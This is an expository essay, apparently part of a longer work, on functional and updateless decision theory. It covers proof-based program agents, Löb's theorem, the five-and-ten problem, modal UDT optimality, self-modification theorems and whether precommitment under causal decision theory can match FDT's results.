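The proposal also includes ways to look for a match. An agent can compare source code, feed many inputs to both processes and look for a difference in output, or check a predictor's record with randomized trials. Such trials could expose a predictor who relies on a gene that merely correlates with people's choices. These checks improve on a graph that the modeller draws by hand, because two people who disagree about an arrow now have something to investigate.

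The repair accepts MacAskill's discontinuities and adds another. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who relies on her nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge. She takes one box against a predictor who simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box when simulated and both when real. Her choice flips in these cases because the repair's advice changes whenever the usable match changes. But the repair also recommends two-boxing against many of the predictors we could meet, and MacAskill objected that FDT then loses much of its appeal.

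A different worry about the fourth step is that it lets the agent ignore a well-supported match if the match would make her prospects look worse. She acts on a match only when she expects a higher payoff from doing so than the CDT estimate. If someone tries to use her predictability to extort money from her, then under the proposal she disregards the match and falls back on CDT. The size of the payoff therefore helps determine which dependencies she takes into account, although one would expect the evidence for them to determine this.

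A causal theorist can object earlier, at the third step. She can run all the proposed tests, agree that the predictor's simulation matches her own decision process, and still take both boxes. The tests show that the two processes give the same answer, but not that she should treat the simulation's answer, which the predictor obtained yesterday, as varying with her choice today.

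## What have the theorems proved, and have they changed the theory?

The equations for FDT and UDT determine a choice only once someone supplies a graph or a mathematical intuition. Several researchers have tried to avoid this dependence by proving theorems about agents they could specify completely, but the assumptions of these theorems can easily include the point in dispute.

### Joyce's representation theorem

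A representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain constraints chooses as if she had assigned probabilities and utilities and picked the act with the highest expected utility. One such constraint is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The version James Joyce published in 1999 concerns an agent who judges what is likely and what is preferable on the supposition that, say, she takes one box. If her judgements satisfy Joyce's axioms, a utility scale and a suitable probability for each supposition will reproduce them.

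Joyce's axioms don't specify how an agent should suppose that she one-boxes. An EDT agent supposes she has learned that she one-boxes, a CDT agent supposes that only her act changes, and both maximize expected utility. The theorem supports maximizing expected utility, which nobody in this dispute rejects, but gives no reason to prefer one kind of supposition to another.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, doubts that representation theorems justify even the part of decision theory that everyone shares. On the orthodox view, an agent's probabilities and utilities are constructed mathematically from her preferences. "Maximize expected utility" then gives her no advice, because if her preferences don't fit the calculation, the calculation must have used the wrong probabilities and utilities for her. The theorems don't show that the constructed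 probabilities match her beliefs. They also require utility to have an upper limit, which excludes puzzles about gambles with unlimited prizes instead of solving them.

Easwaran offers an alternative to the orthodox view but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He takes probabilities and utilities as given and builds up preferences from a weak principle of dominance. This approach wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem either, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about when dominance applies.

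Some people defend maximizing expected utility on the grounds that it almost certainly does well over a long series of choices. Easwaran replies that a series can be good overall and still contain bad choices. This criticism bears more directly on FDT, since causal theorists make the same reply when someone argues that an act is rational because it follows from the best policy.

### How two FairBots cooperate

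The argument from twins depends on two agents being alike enough for one to treat the other's choice as her own. Game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose that each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, and neither owner could gain by submitting a different program, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium". But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make them both defect. A program that instead runs its opponent's code to predict its move will never finish if the opponent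 does the same.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe programs and proofs. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

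The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem settles which occurs. Let □φ mean "PA contains a proof of φ". The theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, if it proved "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", it would also prove that 1 = 2.

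Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of the joint statement provides a proof of each part.
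4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in place of φ.

So both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this result, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission. They attribute the asymmetry between cooperation and defection to FairBot's design, because a FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects by default. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If one owner switched to a program that defects, the remaining FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect, so the owner who switched would get 1 instead of 2.

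A weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues don't think we owe such programs any kindness. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to make you seriously ill, and point out that nobody would infect her friends to repay it.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot would defect against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.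 PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It then cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. If it searched for both proofs in PA, it would not cooperate with itself.

These proofs improve on the comparison with two calculators because the connection between the programs' decisions follows from their code, so nobody has to draw an arrow from one to the other. The programs also don't have to be copies. FairBots written in different languages still cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems.

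The result doesn't prove FDT, though. A causal theorist choosing which program to submit can see that its code will affect how her opponent's program behaves. If her opponent submits FairBot, then by CDT's calculation she should submit FairBot rather than DefectBot. Also, FairBot doesn't compare the expected utility of its two acts. Its designers built in the condition for cooperating, so we can't infer from its success how an agent that does compare acts should imagine the alternatives.

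Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone else and defects against it. This is true even among programs that decide by proofs of this kind. One they call TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so no program can do best against both. They also deny that their theorems show that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because real agents don't exchange source code reliably and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. However, versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length allow FairBots with limited resources to cooperate. They conclude that a better decision theory is possible, but don't claim that it is practical.

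### The five-and-ten problem

A general-purpose agent has to compare acts, and proof-based UDT does this by searching for proofs instead of using Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. As in Dai's version, the agent and its world are both programs, here called A and U, and U returns a utility. A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns this act, then U returns this utility", and takes the act with the highest utility it finds. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this approach and a graph-based one in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

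The proof-based approach works well in Newcomb's problem. In a model by Slepnev, the world program U runs the agent program A once to determine whether box B is filled, and again to determine which boxes A takes. Anyone can check from the code that U returns $1,000,000 if A returns "one box" and $1,000 if A returns "both boxes". A finds proofs of both statements and takes one box.

The trouble appears in a much easier choice, between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if an agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. The wiki page *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which the agent knows that it goes for the most money, infers that if it chooses the $5, the $5 must be more than the $10, and concludes that it should choose the $5.

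Nobody would be taken in by that reasoning, but a program that acts on proofs can be. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, sets out the formal version. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, she gets $5, and if she takes the $10, she gets $0". Suppose that she will act on a proof of P if there is one:

1. If P is provable, she finds the proof and takes the $5.
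2. If she takes the $5, P is true. Its first half is obviously true, and its second half is true because she doesn't take the $10.
3. So PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA proves P.
4. She finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which leads two FairBots to cooperate, also leads this agent to give up $5. The proof is correct and P is true, but P is not a guide to what she should do.

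The argument assumes that she finds the proof of P before she finds a more sensible one. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) gives a complete example in which a separate module searches only for the bad proof and hands it to the agent. The agent confirms that the proof is valid and takes the worse act. Slepnev adds that the same thing could happen by accident. If the world program performs a long calculation before paying out the $10, the natural proof that the $10 is better gets longer, but the bad proof doesn't, because it need not involve that part of the program. An agent that tries short proofs first might therefore find the bad one. A reader tried to prove that this could happen to an agent with an ordinary search, but Slepnev found gaps in successive attempts.

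According to *Embedded Agency*, the problem remains even if real agents are never certain what they will do. An agent who is 95% sure that she faces this choice can go wrong in the same way within that 95%. Uncertainty lets her evaluate an act she probably won't take, but she may still evaluate it badly. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent who is almost certain to take a bad act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. When it considers the best act, it imagines itself damaged and in need of an expensive reset, so it may conclude that the bad act is better.

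Deliberate randomness has another drawback in Newcomb's problem, as cousin_it explained to a reader who proposed randomizing. If the agent and the predictor's model of the agent share one source of randomness, whoever wrote the problem has already told the agent where its copy is. If their sources are independent, the agent learns nothing about the prediction by randomly changing its action.

### Playing chicken

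A better-known remedy is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing acts, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a given act. If it finds one, it immediately takes that act.

This rules out any such proof, provided PA proves only truths. Suppose PA proved "if the agent takes the $10, she gets $0". From the payoffs, PA can also prove "if the agent takes the $10, she gets $10". She can't get both, so PA would prove that she doesn't take the $10. She would then take it, and PA would have proved something false. The bad proof therefore can't exist, so it can't prevent her from finding the good one.

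Modal UDT, a later version that researchers study with provability logic, gets a similar effect from the order of its search. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the acts, looking for a proof that one of them leads to that outcome. If it finds a proof, it takes that act. Otherwise, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if it finds no proofs at all, it takes a default act. In the five-and-ten problem, it looks for a proof that an act yields $10 before it considers $5, so it takes the $10.

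*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same difficulty in agents that use logical inductors instead of proofs. Logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. An agent that never takes some act gets no evidence that it has underestimated the act. For these agents, the counterpart of playing chicken is to try every act occasionally.

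### When is modal UDT optimal?

Benja Fallenstein, working with Easwaran and Soares, proved the closest result in this literature to a general theorem that UDT wins. Its main assumption is that the decision problem is provably fair, meaning one can prove that two agents who do the same thing always get the same outcome. For every such problem, there are true axioms that, when added to PA, let modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get.

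Fairness means that each act has one outcome, so some act leads to the best outcome available. The proof adds the true list of acts and outcomes to PA as an axiom, which lets the agent prove that the best act leads to its outcome. Its search will end there if it hasn't already ended. It can't have ended earlier on a better outcome. If the enlarged system proved that some act led to one, the agent would take that act and, because the system proves only truths, get more than any agent can.

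*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger version, in which modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if its own axioms let it prove what the rival would choose and get. A strong enough axiom about consistency will do, so nobody has to write special axioms for each problem. This matters because giving the agent a list of the right answers may sound like cheating.

For any given problem, the theorem provides a version of modal UDT that solves it, but it doesn't provide one agent that is optimal on every problem. For any fixed version, there is an "evil" problem that checks what that version would do and gives the best outcome only to agents who do something else. This problem is much like the game in which Fiona's copy determines which door is safe, and it counts as fair by the formal definition. A version with stronger axioms can win it, but loses an evil problem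 of its own. One commenter compared the winner's advantage to having longer to think.

The theorem also depends more on the assumption of fairness than it first appears to. Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem satisfies this assumption because the predictor just runs the agent. But the model then reduces to a choice between an act that pays $1,000,000 and an act that pays $1,000, and a two-boxer would choose the million too. She objects that the model already treats the prediction as varying with the act, and the theorem can't resolve that objection.

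Optimality fails for predictors that reason about the agent instead of running it. Suppose that in one problem the agent gets a prize if and only if PA proves that she goes left, and in another if and only if PA proves that she goes right. An agent that always goes the required way can win either prize, but no agent that decides by what is provable, as modal UDT does, can win both. PA can prove that if it were inconsistent, such an agent would do the same thing in both problems, because everything would be provable and she would find the same proofs. If she won both prizes, PA would also prove that she acts differently in the two problems. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

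This matters because the predictors in philosophers' examples can usually work out what an agent will do without running a copy of her. The theorem also does not cover problems in which two agents are both searching for proofs. A comment on *A simple approach to 5-and-10* describes modal UDT as "single player only" and recommends giving up the hope that game theory will follow from a theory of individual choice.

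According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, the theorem also leaves open whether this agent would have done better by acting differently. It establishes only that no other agent would have done better. Its authors chose to ask about other agents because that question seemed easier, although the question about this agent's other actions is what they "really care about". Comparing different agents resembles the early lottery over decision functions, which favoured FDT from the start.

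The second question turns out to be hard even for proofs that look reliable. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents a world program that returns 10 for act 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and returns 5 for act 2. The agent takes act 1 if it can prove that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Since we believe that PA is consistent, we would say that act 1 leads to 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, the result is 0:

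1. If the agent takes act 1, it has found a proof that act 1 leads to 10.
2. PA can also check the agent's computation and prove that it takes act 1, so PA proves that the result is 10.
3. The result is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. A system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the result is 0.

The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Unlike P in the five-and-ten problem, the misleading statement doesn't depend on a proof that the agent avoids act 1, because no such proof exists. Playing chicken removes one source of bad suppositions but leaves others.

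### When would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

One informal argument for FDT was that a correct theory should recommend its own use. Dai and Yudkowsky were already writing about self-modifying agents in 2009, but when Demski, Hsia and Rapoport wrote *Understanding Trust* (2025), they knew of no published theorem showing that UDT passes this test. They offer several, which they call "mathematical sketches". They are motivated by AI safety, where a designer wants to know whether a system would keep the properties she gave it.

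The proof starts with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Some acts in the model are self-modifying, meaning that they force the agent to respond in a certain way to some later observation. Each such act has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. The theorem assumes that the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. The agent can then match any self-modifying policy by imitating the modification and later choosing to respond in the new way. The two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

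Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. They want to allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. Their first theorem about it assumes outright that the agent is free of coordination problems, which they describe as "bold and unjustifiable". A more ambitious theorem replaces that with five assumptions:

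- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying oneself to respond in some way is worth exactly as much as imitating the modification and responding that way anyway.
- The agent expects its later self's part in the best pair of choices to be worth at least as much as if it could already name that choice.
- The agent is certain that the response its later self judges best will also fit best with what it does now.
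- The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not which act that will produce.

In the proof, the second assumption makes a self-modifying act worth the same as an imitation together with the response the act would have forced. That pair can't be worth more than the best possible pair of a present act and a later response. By the third assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if its later self does its part in it. By the fourth, the agent can replace that condition with "my later self follows UDT 1.0", and by the fifth, it already knows that this is true. So self-modification is never better than the best ordinary act.

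Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe. They also think the third assumption is too strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is.

The theorem supports the claim that updateless agents don't need to bind themselves, but it doesn't show that binding would be irrational or that a self-endorsing theory must be correct. It also doesn't support FDT's distinctive account of dependence. Demski and colleagues calculate a policy's value by conditioning on the agent's having it. They describe this as closer to evidential than to causal thinking, and an evidential theorist who was willing to give up updating could accept the whole proof.

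Their discussion of remaining work raises a more basic question about UDT. An agent with limited computing power starts with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics because it hasn't had time to think, so it would be foolish to act forever on whatever plan looked best then. They illustrate what they want instead with a modified counterfactual mugging. The predictor asks the agent for $10 on heads, and on tails pays it $100 if it would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent first sees some practice tosses.

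Whether the agent should pay depends on how the predictor uses that evidence. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, a UDT agent estimates the coin's bias from them and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, a UDT agent pays regardless of what it has seen, since the coin is fair on average. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to learn from its mathematical discoveries in the first kind of case and set them aside in the second, but they don't yet know how to define what such an agent has "observed".

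### Did the technical work change the theory?

When a newcomer to a forum proposed a theory of his own that resembled UDT, someone replied that most people agreed with him about how an ideal agent should act, and that the hard part was "turning the philosophy into math". This comes close to saying that the technical work only writes down what people already believed.

Dai's change from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 fits that description well. Demski and colleagues use a simple case to illustrate the fault he found. An agent must press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn and ask it to choose again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing if it mixes them. The agent knows these rules throughout.

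UDT 1.0 chooses a response to "this is the second turn" while relying on its prior for what happens on the first turn. Suppose that its prior gives a 20% chance to green on the first turn, whatever it does on the second. Pressing green is then worth 20% of $10, or $2, and pressing red is worth 80% of $5, or $4, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way on the first turn, it ends up with $5, although it could have got $10 by pressing green both times. With these payoffs, it makes this mistake whenever it thinks the chance of green on the other turn is less than one-third.

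UDT 1.1 compares complete policies instead. Pressing green on both turns is worth $10, pressing red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it presses green. The right answer is obvious without a theorem. Dai saw that the earlier formula disagreed with it and changed the formula, so the most important revision in UDT's history came from thinking about examples.

The five-and-ten problem is harder to describe in that way. The correct choice is obvious there too, but the failure was not, because it arises only once someone specifies how an agent evaluates acts it won't take. According to cousin_it, Fallenstein first pointed out that misleading proofs might cause trouble for UDT, and other readers then asked for a formal example. That intuition was about how a proof-searching program would behave, and philosophers had not brought it with them from Newcomb's problem.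 The same is true of PrudentBot's need for two proof systems, and of the result that no modal agent can win both of a certain pair of problems. For FairBot, informal reasoning left mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally plausible, and only the proof decided between them.

In the forum exchange, the newcomer doubted that a powerful UDT agent would choose badly in a game where two players each pick a number from 0 to 10. The person replying agreed that it shouldn't, but explained that a proof-based UDT agent would, because of how its designers had defined it. So agreeing on how an ideal agent behaves doesn't show whether a given definition describes one.

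The technical work has changed the agents that researchers study and exposed flaws in their definitions. It hasn't changed the verdicts on Newcomb's problem or the twin prisoner's dilemma, and it gives a committed two-boxer no new reason to take one box. It does cast doubt on the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that FDT's difficulty with impossible suppositions is technical rather than philosophical. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has a precise definition of "if I took the $10" and a valid proof of what follows, yet it still takes the $5. Fixing this requires a better account of what "if" should mean when an agent is deciding what to do, rather than more proofs.

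## Can precommitment do the same work?

An agent who doubts FDT's unfinished account of "if" could try to get the same results more simply, by keeping causal decision theory (CDT) and binding herself in advance to refuse blackmail, pay the driver or take one box. Whether this works depends partly on what "precommitment" means, because people use the word for three different things.

### A lock, a resolution and a policy

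A binding act removes a later choice. Someone who expects blackmail might hand her money to a trustee who will never pay a blackmailer, so that she has nothing left to decide when the demand arrives. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes the ability to bind oneself with a decision tree, which shows every decision an agent might face and where each option leads. An agent with this ability has extra options at every point in the tree, each of which takes her straight to the outcome she would have reached by following some complete plan from there.

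A resolution gives the agent no new options. She decides to refuse and relies on willpower when the letter comes. Meacham points out that this can't improve the results of someone who always follows a standard theory such as CDT. If she resolves to do what CDT will recommend, the result is the same as without the resolution, and if she resolves to do something else, she must either break the resolution or stop following CDT.

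Someone can also have a general policy of doing what she would have bound herself to do if she had had the chance. She needs no trustee and need not have resolved anything beforehand. When the letter arrives, she works out what she would have bound herself to do and does it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents behave this way.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares test this policy with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. She would suffer the same damage and can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

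A CDT agent who receives the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An EDT agent does the same. The blackmailer can foresee this, so both are safe to blackmail.

Suppose the blackmailer recognizes everyone who would pay, but mistakes a fraction *e* of refusers for payers. Payers then lose $1,000 and refusers lose an average of *e* × $1,000,000, so refusing is the better policy if *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this is a slip, since refusers would then lose only $110 on average. Their conclusion is correct for 0.11%, where refusers lose an average of $1,100.

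By the same calculation, a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor should be willing to pay up to $1,000 for a device that forces her to refuse. At an error rate of 0.09%, where refusers lose $900 on average, the device is worth $100. At 0.2%, the device leaves her worse off, because she loses $2,000 on average by refusing when she could have paid the blackmailer $1,000. An agent who binds herself before she knows how accurate the blackmailer is may therefore regret it. She would do better to bind herself to refuse only blackmailers who are accurate enough.

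### What must a CDT agent know, and when?

CDT recommends binding only when binding would cause something good. The agent has to think of the danger before the blackmailer makes her prediction, and needs a device that the blackmailer will notice or foresee and that costs less than it is expected to save. If the agent sees a 1% chance of meeting a blackmailer with an error rate of 0.01%, binding is worth 1% of $900, or $9. The legal fees for setting up the trust would exceed that, so CDT would recommend against it. Yudkowsky and Soares have such costs in mind when they call reliance on precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical".

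The expense of precommitment matters less when more is at stake. In the problem with two transparent boxes, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent who binds herself to leave the $1,000 if she sees that box B is full raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. (The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty and the agent takes the $1,000.) A CDT agent who knows that she will face these boxes should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for the binding, provided she can get it before the prediction.

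Soares and Fallenstein show how much depends on that proviso. Their agent gets one chance to rewrite its own decision procedure. Someone then copies it, and each copy gets another chance to rewrite its procedure before the copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the same payoffs as in the FairBots' game.

Before the copying, CDT recommends rewriting the procedure so that it cooperates, because the rewrite will cause both copies to cooperate and get 2 points each instead of 1. After the copying, CDT recommends leaving the procedure alone, because one copy's rewrite has no effect on the other. A copy that cooperated would get one point less, whether the other cooperated or defected.

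The agent's goals stay the same, and only the events it could cause by rewriting itself have changed. This is why a CDT agent that redesigns itself will still do badly in Newcomblike problems that have already begun.

### Predictors who looked too early

Soares and Fallenstein designed the retro blackmail problem to exploit this weakness. A researcher steals the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident of being paid. After the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and works out from the stolen code whether the system will take it.

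A system that follows CDT declines the rewrite. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on its old code, so nothing it does now can change that prediction. If the researcher has predicted that it will commit itself, no threat will come and the commitment is useless. If the researcher has predicted that it won't, the threat will come, and committing will raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein say that such a system might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher foresees that the system will decline and therefore blackmails it.

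An FDT agent reasons that the researcher is working out the decision it is making now. If that decision is to commit, the researcher will have predicted this and won't release the virus.

Choosing a whole policy doesn't help a CDT agent in retro blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless version of CDT, which picks the policy with the best causal effects before considering its observations. This agent refuses to pay when the researcher's prediction will depend causally on its policy. In retro blackmail it still pays, because a policy chosen now can't influence what the researcher learned from the old code.

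Meacham describes a similar case without computers. A predictor fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the agent is born. A CDT agent cannot affect what is in box B, however good she is at precommitting, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

A causal theorist can reply that these agents have made no mistake. The system's programmers could have prevented the blackmail by writing different code, but the system couldn't, just as an agent can't choose what a predictor learned before the agent was born. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that a CDT agent can't get all of FDT's winnings by planning ahead.

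### Six theories compared

MacDermott and colleagues also use their analysis of FDT to classify its rivals by whether an agent conditions on what she has observed and whether she considers evidential, causal or logical connections. Combining these options gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
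| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT does what a CDT agent would have bound herself to do before the prediction, given the chance. It therefore takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. But it defects against a twin, because the twins observe nothing before they choose, so ignoring observations doesn't change what CDT recommends.

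MacDermott and colleagues explain that to act as she would have bound herself to act, an agent must evaluate her rule for responding to observations and stop conditioning on the observation she has made. Mechanical blackmail shows why the first step isn't enough. If the agent compares the rules "pay" and "refuse" but takes it as given that the letter has arrived, she pays, because people who have the letter lose $1,000 if they pay and $1,000,000 if they refuse.

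Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three columns. It also avoids FDT's difficulty in discovering logical connections, because someone using it needs to know only how agents' rules correlate with their results. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and expect the two to disagree only about questionable problems such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, the argument from precommitment gives a reason to stop updating, but not yet a reason to prefer FDT to updateless EDT.

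### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

CDT and EDT agents would both precommit to leaving the $1,000 if they knew they would face the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted.

A causal theorist sees a gap in this argument. Binding herself before the prediction causes the blackmailer to leave her alone, but refusing to pay once she has the letter causes $1,000,000 of damage and prevents nothing. Her good reason for binding herself no longer applies by then, so the argument needs a further premise to connect the two acts. Philosophers proposed such premises well before FDT.

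Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice" in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will want to do later and considers only the plans she will then be willing to carry out. In the desert, a sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that she will refuse to pay, so she rules out the plan of promising and paying. A resolute hitchhiker adopts that plan because it is the best one, and carries it out because she adopted it. She does better by her own preferences without anyone forcing her to pay.

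David Gauthier also thought that the value of a plan could make it rational to carry it out, but he later added a condition. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he argued that an agent should keep to a plan only if she expects to do better by keeping to it than she would have done had she never adopted it. A hitchhiker's plan to pay for a ride out of the desert still meets this condition once she reaches the city, because paying leaves her alive and $1,000 poorer, whereas without the plan she would have died.

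Gauthier's test and FDT give different answers when a deterrent fails. Suppose an agent planned to refuse all blackmail, but the blackmailer misjudged her and ran the program. Keeping to the plan will cost her $1,000,000, whereas without the plan she would have paid $1,000. By Gauthier's test she should therefore give in, although under FDT she should still refuse. Gauthier's test also implies that someone who planned to take Left in MacAskill's Bomb should abandon the plan on seeing the bomb. Many people will prefer these answers, but an agent who follows the test can't deter a blackmailer who knows she will give in on receiving the letter. An agent who follows FDT keeps the deterrent, but must accept the disaster on the rare occasions when it fails.

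Meacham's cohesive decision theory comes closest to updateless decision theory (UDT). It evaluates complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face, including every state of belief she could be in. The value of a strategy S is

> CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

Here *w* is a way the world might be, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued it, and ic(w : S) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows strategy S. The supposition can be read causally or evidentially, so the theory has a causal version and an evidential one. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation.

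Unlike McClennen's agent, an agent who follows cohesive decision theory need not have made a plan. In counterfactual mugging, for example, she first hears about the game after the coin has landed, so she has no earlier resolution to keep, but she can still ask what she would have bound herself to do.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs rather than her present ones. He replied that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by her present beliefs, the question assumes what is in dispute. The strategy also takes her present beliefs into account when it assigns her an act. For her initial beliefs, he prefers to use the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence, because choosing the first ones she ever had looks arbitrary. People disagree about what those evidence-free beliefs are, and the theory's advice can change with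 them.

Meacham's proposed justification for his theory is that it gives "the intuitively correct prescriptions". This appeal to verdicts about cases doesn't explain why an act becomes rational because the agent would once have bound herself to it. Someone who finds paying the mugger absurd can also use the same standard against him.

### The toxin and the drug

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether an agent can get these benefits just by resolving to act. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account before the time comes to drink. You keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring someone to punish you if you don't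 drink, so you can't bind yourself to drinking.

You would clearly benefit from intending to drink. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on our reasons for acting, and that we can't form one at will just because having it would be useful.

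On McClennen's and Gauthier's theories, you can win the prize because you will have a reason to drink, namely that drinking completes a plan that leaves you nearly $1,000,000 better off than you would have been without it. FDT may also recommend drinking, depending on what the scanner detects. Suppose it is 99% accurate at telling who would drink once paid, and that a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000. Someone who would drink can then expect $980,100, compared with $10,000 for someone who wouldn't, so FDT recommends drinking. If the scanner instead detects a state of mind that doesn't depend on what you would do tomorrow, drinking gains nothing, and FDT recommends collecting the money and pouring the toxin away. Yudkowsky and Soares could call this version of the problem unfair, because it rewards a mental state instead of behaviour.

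The puzzle therefore doesn't refute FDT, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks a CDT agent could get the same results by willpower. The agent can't sincerely intend to drink as long as she believes she will have no reason to. She would have to change her view about what counts as a reason, which is what adopting FDT or resolute choice amounts to.

Derek Parfit rejected the step from binding to acting. He argued that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act in a certain way even if acting that way is not rational. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

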